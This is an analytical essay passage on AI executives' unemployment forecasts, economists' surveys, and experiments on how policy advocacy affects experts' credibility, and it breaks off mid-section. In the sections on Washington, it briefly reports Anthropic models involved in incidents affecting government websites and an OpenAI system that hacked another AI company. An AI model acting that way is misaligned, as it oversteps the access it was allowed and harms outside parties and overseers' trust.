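Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They ranked jobs by "observed exposure", which combines what AI could theoretically do with how people actually use it, and gives more weight to uses in which the model does the task itself. The rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower, according to a summary on the business site Digital Applied (2026). The result was only marginally significant, so chance could plausibly have produced it. The economists found no detectable rise in overall unemployment.

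By July 2026 Peter McCrory had more recent government data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude often automates had not risen relative to that of other workers. Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest in decades. But McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI had weakened over the past year.

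Hiring can weaken without any rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI, partly because the government classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job and applies unsuccessfully for analyst positions is not counted as an unemployed analyst. Comparisons of unemployment by occupation therefore leave out the people Amodei was most worried about, so studies of hiring matter more here than the reassuring unemployment averages.

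On this evidence, Amodei was right about which workers AI would affect first. But the effect is far smaller than he forecast. He predicted the loss of half the jobs, while the evidence shows a relative fall of 13% in employment, or a 14% drop in the rate of finding jobs. Predicting which workers would be affected first did not require inside knowledge. In the same month as Amodei's interview, Aneesh Raman, an executive at LinkedIn, warned in The New York Times that AI was breaking the bottom rungs of the career ladder for junior programmers, paralegals and retail staff.

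### Hinton and the radiologists

It is too early to judge Amodei's forecast, but the deadline for a similar, older one has passed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years, because computers would read scans better than any human. Hinton's research made today's AI possible, and he was working at Google at the time. Ten years later the number of radiologists is growing, and it is projected to rise by roughly 26% over the coming decades.

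Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which Hinton explained why his forecast was wrong. The radiologist's time is a significant part of the cost of a scan, so as AI helped radiologists read faster, scans became cheaper and hospitals did more of them. He had also misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and spent the day interpreting scans, but other radiologists do much more than that.

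Both of Hinton's mistakes were about work and markets. A hospital manager could have corrected him on what radiologists do, and a health economist could have told him what happens when scans get cheaper. He was roughly right that the technology would come, though he now calls his timing "way early". He estimates that regulators have since approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans.

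Any forecast about office jobs can be wrong because it leaves out some of the tasks a job involves. According to McCrory, no occupation in the Labor Department's catalog has all its tasks handled by Claude. People who think paralegals only review documents will expect AI to replace paralegals sooner than it does.

The first mistake does not apply as easily to tax preparation, because a household needs only one tax return a year however cheap it becomes, while patients could use many more scans than they were getting. The case supports asking people in an occupation before making policy for it, which is a narrower conclusion than the Townhall columnist's, that politicians should be wary of heavy-handed rules on AI.

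### The May 2026 retreat

On 26 May 2026 Altman told Matt Comyn, the chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact (Rogelberg 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*). Altman also said that he and his executives had been right in their technological predictions (Axios, *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric*). This agrees with Todd's scoring and with Altman's own judgment in 2022 that his economic predictions were probably bad.

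Altman admitted that fewer entry-level office jobs had gone by May 2026 than he expected. It is hard to say exactly what he was wrong about, because he had not given an unemployment rate or a date for the wider economy. He warned in June 2025 that entry-level jobs were at risk, and had said that customer service jobs would soon be "totally, totally gone". But he also said on a podcast in 2025 that people always find new things to do.

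He changed his mind partly because of his own experience. He had tried letting AI answer his messages but went back to writing them himself because he cared about dealing with people, and he said this had "really updated" his view of the future of jobs. One executive's preference about his own messages is weak evidence about what employers will do to cut costs, and the payroll and hiring data would have been a better reason to change his mind.

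Altman kept much of the warning. He still expected customer support jobs mostly to disappear, and said wider disruption "still may" happen. The Next Web took his remarks to mean that he had changed his view of when the disruption would come and what form it would take. OpenAI had assumed in its April paper, published seven weeks earlier, that large disruption was coming, and in August it was still funding research into the paper's ideas.

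Amodei had not admitted error, although Rogelberg wrote that he and Altman were both "admitting they were wrong". On 5 May, on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, Amodei argued that people would expand whatever part of a job AI left them. Besides the Jevons paradox, he drew on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If a machine instantly does nine-tenths of a job, the last tenth still takes a person as long as before, so the person can do the whole job at most ten times as fast.

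The example is less comforting than it sounds. If each worker produces ten times as much, everyone keeps their job only if customers buy ten times as much. Sales would have to grow by 58% a year to increase tenfold in five years. Few markets could grow that fast, and the amount people buy usually changes more slowly than prices do.

Amodei made a similar point. He said AI was "moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that an economy strained more than usual can behave strangely and suffer "big disruption". He also said companies could either do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which takes creativity. Lichtenberg noted that this caveat described when the Jevons paradox stops working, and suggested that Amodei might have changed his tone because of new evidence or because a gloomy forecast had become too damaging for a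 company in a dispute with the Pentagon. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares.

In June Amodei repeated his warning, writing that significant and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Business Today's *'We should do everything we can to prevent it'* (2026) reported his argument that governments and businesses should not accept mass unemployment as the price of progress. The headlines were therefore half right, because Altman took back part of a vague forecast, while Amodei added a hopeful possibility to a precise forecast that he never withdrew.

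Amodei's later statements are less precise. Anyone can check in 2030 whether unemployment reached 10%, but not whether there was a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss, the phrase he used in June. McCrory took a bigger risk of being proved wrong when he predicted in July that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year. McCrory's and Amodei's forecasts could both come true, but only if unemployment stayed low until mid-2027 and then rose past 10% in less than three years.

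McCrory conceded that if AI began to automate innovation, standard economic models allowed for something like the explosive change that Amodei expects, though he did not think it would come on Amodei's schedule. Neither man has said publicly how likely he thinks unemployment is to reach 10% by 2030. Anthropic could publish both estimates, which would be more informative than another essay.

### Where economists and AI specialists disagree

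The survey by Karger and colleagues asked economists and AI specialists the same questions, so it can show whether the two groups disagree about AI itself, how quickly firms adopt it, or employment. The specialists were 27 people from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy.

The researchers described three futures for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it is a collaborator that can handle almost any freelance programming job that would take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents estimated how likely each future was, then forecast the economy twice, first allowing for their own uncertainty about AI and then assuming a given future had arrived. This separates their beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the economy.

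| Median forecast (average in the first row) | Economists | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | 61% | 62% |
| Share of work hours with AI's help in 2050, if progress is rapid | 62% | 60% |
| Annual growth in the late 2020s, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Annual growth in the late 2040s, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment in 2050, if progress is rapid | 6% | 8% |
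| Workers' share of national income in 2050, if progress is rapid | 45% | 40% |

Economists and AI specialists agree almost exactly about how far AI will advance by 2030 and how widely people will eventually use it. They disagree about growth, jobs and workers' share of income, mostly over the long run. But even the AI specialists' median forecast for 2050, if AI has surpassed people at most tasks, is 8% unemployment. That is below the bottom of Amodei's range, and it is for twenty years after his deadline. For 2030, economists expected 5% unemployment overall and 6% if AI progress were rapid. Amodei's forecast is therefore unusually high among people who work on AI as well as among economists.

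The differences within each group were larger than those between the groups. Karger and colleagues measured where these differences came from, and an example shows how. Two economists both expect 5% unemployment without rapid progress and 6% with it. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other a 30% chance, so their overall forecasts are 5.1% and 5.3%. If instead both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one expects it to bring 6% unemployment and the other 12%, their forecasts are about 5.1% and 6%. The disagreement about what AI does to the economy produces a much bigger gap than the disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

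The real forecasts followed the second pattern. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for 84% of the variation in forecasts of unemployment in 2030. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do accounted for 15%, and disagreement about how far AI would advance accounted for only 0.2%.

The researchers discuss weaknesses in their method. Each future combined advances in thinking, programming and robotics, so two people who both imagined "rapid" progress may have imagined different machines, and some disagreement about AI may have looked like disagreement about economics. The survey also showed respondents charts of past growth and employment, which may have kept their forecasts close to the past. It sampled researchers and engineers from AI companies rather than chief executives. Amodei and the economists disagree about AI as well as about jobs. He thinks that AI better than people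 at essentially everything could be only a year or two away, whereas they gave even the rapid future a 14% chance by 2030.

Todd's results suggest that the economists, like nearly everyone else, expected AI to improve too slowly. Bringing them closer to Amodei's view of AI progress would change their economic forecasts less than he might hope. If the median economist became certain of rapid progress, their forecast for unemployment in 2030 would rise from 5% to 6%. In a partial test of this, a second panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

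The economists' reasoning is more open to challenge on adoption. Their most common explanation for why such capable AI would change growth so little was that firms take a long time to use a new technology well, as they did with electricity, cars and personal computers. They expected people to do about 10% of work hours with AI's help in 2030. On Todd's closely related measure, the figure had already reached 5.7% by the end of 2025. If adoption keeps beating expectations, the economists will lose one of their main reasons for expecting small effects, though they will still have others, including the new jobs they think will replace some of the old ones.

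In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) reports that almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. These results give little support to Amodei's forecast, but they don't show that economists have ruled it out.

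The same panel was more worried about pay. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers in advanced countries, and only 13% disagreed. If the majority is right, an accountant could keep a job but earn a third less, and the unemployment rate would not change. J. Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found in 2026 that employment in the American sectors most exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

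## Whether speaking outside one's field costs credibility

If Amodei's jobs forecast fails, Anthropic might lose credibility on other subjects too. Someone who remembers that 20% unemployment never came may shrug off the company's next warning about hacking, a subject it knows far better than its audience does. This objection to scope creep applies even if the economic proposals are good, as long as listeners hold a mistake about one subject against the speaker on another.

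### One reputation or two

How much credibility a lab loses over a wrong forecast depends heavily on the listener, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a senator is 70% sure that a lab is reliable. Reliable sources get an economic forecast wrong 30% of the time, and unreliable ones 80% of the time. The lab forecasts a jump in unemployment that never happens. Out of 100 labs like this one, 70 would be reliable, and 21 of those would have got the forecast wrong, as would 24 of the 30 unreliable ones. Only 21 of the 45 labs with wrong forecasts are reliable, so the senator's confidence falls to about 47%. A second wrong forecast would lower it to about 25%.

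That calculation treats reliability as a single trait. A senator who thinks understanding AI models and understanding labor markets are separate skills would trust the lab less on economics but stay at 70% on hacking. A senator who finds the two views equally plausible would end up at about 58%.

The lab might also be right. A correct forecast would raise the first senator's confidence to 89%, and before the result is known, the average across the possible outcomes is still exactly 70%. So a lab loses no credibility on average by forecasting unemployment, as long as it is as good at economics as its audience assumes. If it is worse, and gets such forecasts wrong 60% of the time, the senator's confidence will average about 64% afterwards. Altman was therefore sensible as well as modest to play down his economic predictions in 2022, because doing so encouraged listeners to judge them separately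 from his claims about AI.

People can judge competence field by field more easily than they can judge honesty that way. A chemist can be excellent at chemistry and hopeless at economics, but someone who slants an economic forecast to help a share sale might slant a safety report too. A lab therefore risks more credibility if listeners think it slanted the forecast than if they think it made a mistake.

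### Scientists who recommend policies

Most of the experiments are about scientists. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University invented a climate expert called Dr. Dave Wilson and showed each participant one of six Facebook posts under his name. According to Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, the 1,235 participants were a nationally representative sample of Americans. Some read that Wilson was a climate scientist and others that he was the chief meteorologist at a local television station. In the mildest post, he reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. Other posts described the risks, weighed two policies against each other or urged action without saying what kind. In one of the two strongest posts, he called for limits on power plant emissions, and in the other for more nuclear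 power stations.

Only the nuclear post measurably lowered his credibility, and a report in Eos, written before the paper came out in 2017, described the fall as slight. But about 200 people read each post, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much ratings vary. The other posts may also have lowered his credibility slightly.

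To explain the nuclear result, the researchers suggested that people may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to expand nuclear power. If so, readers objected more to a suspected ulterior motive than to advocacy. An AI company that moves from discussing hacking to discussing taxes invites the same suspicion, and critics such as Sacks have already voiced it.

Some of the same researchers then tested several topics. In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues surveyed 2,453 American adults in late 2015. Each participant read part of a newspaper opinion piece by Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He either gave only information or also made a mild or a controversial proposal. Participants then rated him on nine qualities, such as intelligence and honesty, on an eight-point scale. The average rating was 5.77 (standard deviation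 1.42).

The researchers later found errors in their data and published corrected figures in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019). The table uses these figures to compare each proposal with the version that gave only information.

| Subject | Mild proposal | Change in credibility | Controversial proposal | Change in credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | −0.38 |
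| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medical use | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28 | Limits on coastal development | +0.26 |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.30 | Mandatory measures | −0.01 |

Chance could easily explain both marijuana figures and the −0.01 for climate change, and the +0.22 for hand-washing signs is borderline. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the other four. No mild proposal clearly hurt Wilson's credibility, and two clearly helped it. Proposing compulsory flu shots lowered it by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants rated that proposal the most controversial of the eight, and the researchers thought it might have felt more personal than a rule about building near the coast, which would never affect most people.

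On this evidence, AI labs would risk little credibility by asking for better labor statistics or unemployment offices that can process claims, since hardly anyone objects to either. A tax on every use of AI is more like the flu shots because it would affect everyone who uses the product.

Beall and colleagues also asked participants why they thought Wilson had written the piece. After reading his call for compulsory shots, people were less likely to think he wanted to inform or serve the public, and more likely to think he was promoting his political views or himself. Participants who thought he wanted to serve the public found him more credible on every subject, while those who thought he was after personal gain found him less so. Believing he had political motives made no measurable difference to his credibility once the researchers accounted for the other motives. Because participants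 formed their own opinions of his motives, the survey can't prove that those opinions caused the ratings. People may simply think better of the motives of someone they already trust.

A more recent experiment, reported in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), had a more favorable result. Nearly 1,000 Dutch adults read an article by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version, and half read one in which he urged people to get rid of their tiles. Participants found the advocate more credible overall, especially in his sensitivity and care for society, but his appeal made them no more likely to feel called to action.

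In the advocate's version, the professor also admitted that the effects of climate policy are hard to calculate and said that he had removed his own tiles. Readers may have responded well to his candor or to his following his own advice, rather than to the advocacy. If following his own advice helped, an executive who proposes a tax on AI might do better to pay something first.

Other research is less reassuring. *Preregistration*, the plan for a large experiment on trust in climate scientists, cites a 2020 study by Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that they themselves or the government needed to change what they were doing. Van Sebille and colleagues describe a survey by Viktoria Cologna and others in which advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. 74% of the Americans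 surveyed thought climate scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. Perhaps people expect scientists to take sides and adjust for it.

### Elections and parties

The costs are much larger when scientists take sides in an election. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang (2023, *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*) showed a summary of the endorsement to half of a group of 4,260 Americans. The others read about the journal's new visual design.

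Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered belief that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, and belief that it was unbiased by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly or not at all. Averaged over everyone in the analysis, belief that the journal was well informed fell by about 0.27 standard deviations, about as much as Wilson lost over compulsory flu shots, but almost all of the fall was among Trump supporters. The one-sided loss matters to a lab that wants Congress to pass a testing law, since it will probably need votes from both parties.

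People also acted on their distrust. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, at a time when Americans were searching for the subject more than ever. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s articles, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. They passed up scientific information because of the journal's politics, treating its reputation as a single thing, as the first senator did. The endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump on the issues it raised.

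Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement also trusted American scientists in general less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Zhang suspects that this happened because *Nature* is so famous that people take it to represent science. People may see OpenAI and Anthropic as representing AI in the same way, so smaller labs and academic safety researchers might lose credibility because of what Amodei and Altman say.

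Surprise increased the loss of trust. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had taken it for granted. AI executives have been talking about jobs and taxes for years, so their next proposal should surprise fewer people than their first did. The experiment can't show how long the loss of trust lasted, because Zhang questioned each participant only once.

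Recommending longer unemployment benefits is very different from endorsing a candidate, and an experiment on scientists' social media posts offers a closer comparison. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate the credibility of academics in invented profiles that used real posts. Participants found politically neutral academics the most credible. They rated moderately Democratic academics 7% less credible and moderately Republican ones 9% less. The drop was 11% for strongly Democratic academics and 39% for strongly Republican ones. The main results were the same in a second sample of 2,000 people.

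The posts covered five subjects, including income redistribution, which a wealth fund or a basic income would involve. Alabrese and colleagues attributed the penalty largely to respondents who disagreed with the academic's politics. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic academics about equally, while Republicans tended to prefer moderately Republican ones. So a lab that proposes higher taxes on capital may lose less credibility with Democrats than with Republicans. Anthropic's support for Trump accounts could have the opposite effect.

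In a further test, Alabrese and colleagues used only economists. Republicans found economists less credible for merely sharing research on a politically charged subject if it conflicted with Republican politics, even though the economists were speaking about their own field. LeCun's advice to leave the subject of jobs to economists may therefore produce better forecasts that some people still don't believe.

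The experiments are hard to apply to scope creep, mainly because they rarely compare an expert speaking inside their field with the same expert speaking outside it. Most compare how strongly a scientist takes sides, or how controversial the proposal is. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists about speaking outside their field, and most thought it more acceptable to give opinions within their expertise. They also expected opinions outside it to hurt their reputation slightly and opinions within it to help slightly. But they were guessing how the public would react, and the same scientists had overestimated the penalty for political posts.

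### Chief executives

Unlike scientists, companies have something to sell. In 2015 Indiana passed a religious freedom law that critics said would let businesses turn away gay customers, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke against it. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel tested his influence in an experiment published in 2019. People who read that Cook feared discrimination supported the law less, but the same concern had about the same effect when it came from a politician. Cook's stand also made people more willing to buy Apple products, mainly people who already supported same-sex marriage. Chatterji became OpenAI's first chief economist in 2024.

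Later research found more reason for concern. In an experiment published in 2021, Vanessa Burbano hired people online for a short job and told some of them where the employer stood on a political controversy. Workers who disagreed with the employer did less optional extra work, while those who agreed did no more than usual. Zhang found a similar pattern, with opponents punishing the speaker more than supporters rewarded them. In a 2018 Stanford survey, 35% of Americans could think of a product they used less because of a position its company or chief executive had taken, and 20% could think of one they used more.

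None of this research measured whether customers believed the company about its own products. A shopper who was furious with Cook over Indiana could still trust Apple's figures on battery life. The people who matter most to a safety lab are also legislators and officials rather than shoppers, and they have to decide whether to act on a claim about a model they can't examine themselves.

Christine Critchley, cited by Beall and colleagues, found that people trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones because they thought the latter were more interested in personal gain. AI labs face that distrust whether they talk about hacking or taxes. In Kotcher's experiment, Wilson had no product to sell. Van Sebille and colleagues note that scientists' high standing gives them some leeway, but AI labs have less. In a 2025 Bentley-Gallup survey, only 31% of Americans trusted businesses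 some or a lot to use AI responsibly.

A correct forecast can raise trust in a distrusted company more than in a trusted one. With the invented numbers, a listener who starts out 30% sure that a lab is reliable climbs to 60% after a right forecast and drops to about 14% after a wrong one. A listener who starts out 70% sure climbs only to 89% after a right forecast. A distrusted company therefore has a lot to gain from forecasts that people can check soon, such as McCrory's one-year forecast for unemployment.

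A researcher could test whether speaking outside one's field makes a speaker less credible by giving random groups the same warning about AI and hacking. Some groups would first read that the speaker had proposed a token tax, others that the speaker had wrongly forecast mass unemployment, and the rest would read only the warning. Presenting the speaker as an AI executive to some readers and a labor economist to others would show how much the speaker's job matters.

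### Speaking against one's own interest

A distrusted speaker can win trust by taking a position from which he has nothing to gain. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a statement about the power of the courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

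In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished the suspicion that a speaker's background has limited what they know from the suspicion that the speaker is telling the audience what it wants to hear. Students in their experiment read a politician's speech attacking a company for pollution. The speech persuaded them more if they believed the politician had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience, because they would not expect such a speech in either case. Students also thought the politician less sincere when the speech suited the audience.

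By this standard, Amodei's forecast in May 2025 ought to have been unusually believable, because he was warning about the product he sold. His hopeful remarks to financial firms a year later were welcome to that audience, so listeners who remembered both had more reason to discount the second.

But the effect depends on listeners agreeing about what the speaker's interest is. A prisoner plainly doesn't want harsher judges, but people disagree about whether bleak warnings serve AI executives' interests. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), such warnings frighten consumers but help companies raise money, because they suggest that only a few companies can build AI safely. In Axios' interview *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage" and called the idea that AI would destroy half of American jobs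 "complete nonsense". Someone who shares his view will hear a warning about jobs as a sales pitch, so the executive giving it won't have the advantage that Walster's criminal had.

AI companies lose further credibility when they keep building the technology they warn about. Another Axios column observed that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear either hypocrisy or marketing based on fear. A person who quits is harder to dismiss. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after only four months and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". His warning had 142 million views on X within 36 hours. Common Dreams reported that Senator Sanders seized on it because it came from "the very people building this technology". Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years. Coxon's may have been more convincing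 because he gave up his job, although Axios attributed the reaction to the warning's tone and timing.

Coxon was warning about human extinction, so his case is evidence about how people receive warnings that involve personal sacrifice, but it provides little evidence about economic warnings. The closest economic equivalent would be an executive who paid a tax on AI before anyone required it.

### Public opinion in 2026

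AI is unpopular in polls, and some executives blame warnings about it. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, reported in March 2026, 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Axios noted that this made AI less popular than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the San Francisco Standard in April that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences.

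The poll measured opinions of AI, not of the people who run AI companies, and the two can move in opposite directions because someone who believes Amodei's forecast has an excellent reason to dislike AI. If executives had no credibility, their warnings would not frighten people, as Lehane complains they do. The rise since 2024 in the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs is compatible with people believing the warnings, though they may also have drawn that conclusion from layoffs or from using the software themselves.

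Pollsters would need to ask more specific questions to detect whether a company loses credibility by speaking outside its field. They could ask people whether they trust Anthropic about hacking and whether they trust it about unemployment, then repeat both questions after the company had made an economic proposal. If trust on hacking held up while trust on unemployment fell, people would be judging the company's credibility separately on each subject.

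### Complaints from Washington

Lawmakers have complained about AI executives more openly than voters have. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported on 24 October that members of Congress and officials from both parties wished the executives would stop talking and build their products safely. Lawmakers told Curi that the executives' message switched too often between prosperity and doom, sometimes at the same event. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, had written to Amodei that month complaining about his "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said that people could not trust billionaires with decisions about safety.

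The complaint about switching messages is serious because it doesn't depend on any forecast failing. A senator who heard Amodei's optimism in May and his renewed warning in June could see that the two were hard to reconcile. If reliable sources contradict themselves less often than unreliable ones, the senator immediately has a reason to trust him less.

A person can believe, as Amodei does, that AI will both create great wealth and put many people out of work. Executives might sound more consistent if they gave probabilities for the two outcomes together, instead of stressing one or the other depending on the occasion.

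None of the lawmakers Curi quotes complained that AI companies had proposed wage insurance, public wealth funds or longer unemployment benefits. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, mentioned jobs, but as a reason for Democrats to campaign against the industry's political money. The complaints about specific conduct concerned safety, which is the labs' own field. Amodei met President Trump in late September and did not mention that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and then published a blog post on a Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after it finished reviewing the incidents.

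Anthropic also caused confusion with a draft safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed. The bill defined a catastrophe as an incident that caused at least 50 deaths. State laws in California and elsewhere already define catastrophes by the number of deaths. Anthropic's head of public affairs then withdrew parts of the bill, and Curi reported that this reversal added to the distrust.

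Washington's response to the companies' economic ideas had been closer to indifference. In April, soon after OpenAI published its industrial policy paper, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* called such pitches possible "pipe dreams", given how often Congress had failed to pass laws on privacy and social media. It concluded that companies could propose sweeping policies that were unlikely to be adopted and still claim to have warned Washington. Lehane said that OpenAI would concentrate on the states, where the chances were better in an election year. Lawmakers who expect a proposal to fail have little reason to hold it against the company, but it doesn't lead them to trust the company more either.

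Even when AI labs keep to technical subjects, much of the reaction can follow party lines. When Amodei, Altman and Musk warned about the dangers of AI and called for more government oversight in September, President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). House Democrats met in private to discuss what to do. Some Republicans were exceptions, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who opened an investigation into OpenAI after one of its systems hacked another AI company.

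The labs had already lost some trust in Washington over how they handled safety, and that distrust may spread to other subjects more easily than distrust caused by a bad forecast. An official who thinks Anthropic hid an incident has reason to doubt its next reports on both hacking and jobs, while one who thinks Amodei is a poor economist can still believe him about hacking.

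## Whether joining economic policy to safety rules gains or loses support

Anthropic released its proposal for testing AI models and its plan for unemployment on the same day in June 2026, but as separate documents, so a lawmaker could back one and ignore the other. People who want strong safety rules disagree about whether to keep the two subjects apart. Some would talk only about dangerous capabilities, so that a testing law can win votes from both parties. Others would connect safety with jobs and shared wealth, because most people worry more about work than about AI escaping human control.

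### Two strategies

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Because the statement made only that claim, people who disagreed about much else could sign it, and hundreds of scientists and executives did, including Amodei and Altman. Hendrycks told The New York Times that his group had not wanted to push a menu of 30 policies, because that "dilutes the message".

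Amodei was similarly restrained in Anthropic's testing proposal, writing that the government should be able to block a model only for the four dangers in the proposal, and that the law should guard against political favoritism. This gives Republicans less reason to fear that a future administration would use a testing law to punish companies for their politics or layoffs.

The case for a broader message comes partly from campaigners who think warnings about existential risk have failed. "People simply don't react well to being told about the existential risk of AI," wrote Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Philip Trippenbach works at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI. He and his colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers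 unlike anything they have experienced. They would talk about jobs and children instead, and they expect the resulting public pressure to create "policy demand" for rules on the larger dangers too.

In March 2026 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, took a message of this kind to the unions. Birnbaum and Seddiq report in *AI schism grips Washington as Tech, Labor vie for upper hand* that he asked a conference of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, who wanted AI that "makes us all economically obsolete". Liz Shuler, the federation's president, said she was fed up with people "who don't talk about work and workers". She is unlikely to put much effort into a campaign about model testing that never mentions work or workers.

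A speech or statement can raise economic and safety concerns together without requiring its supporters to agree on economic policy, as a bill joining the two would. In October 2025 Tegmark's institute published a statement that listed concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction but made only one demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, both signed it without having to agree about taxes.

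Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has also kept his proposals on AI safety and jobs separate. In the autumn of 2025 he introduced a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to have the government evaluate advanced AI systems, and another with Mark Warner, also a Democrat, to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. A senator who disliked one bill could still vote for the other.

### Which warnings move people

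Job losses are a widespread worry. In Pew's late June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. That share had risen fastest among adults under 30, from 61% in 2024 to 73% (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Even among people aged 65 and over, who have the least to lose at work, it was 63%.

However, other worries about AI are at least as strong as the worry about jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports how Americans expect AI to affect 13 areas of life, seven covered in a spring survey and six in a summer one. More people expected a bad effect than a good one on jobs, by 46 points, but the gap was 50 points for children's safety online and 63 points for privacy. A campaigner who wanted to start from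 the most common fear would therefore start with privacy.

Trippenbach and his colleagues tested which topics would persuade people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages on six topics, four messages at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

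This method ranks messages against each other, so the winner might still persuade few people to do anything. The researchers' own focus groups also give a reason to doubt the jobs message. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and they rarely connected the danger with politics, as the strategy needs them to do. The test also did not measure whether people who sign a petition about jobs will go on to support testing models for biological weapons.

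Advocates of a narrow message might fear that talk about jobs will distract people from the risk of extinction. Researchers have mostly studied the opposite worry, that talk about extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Participants read five news headlines about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

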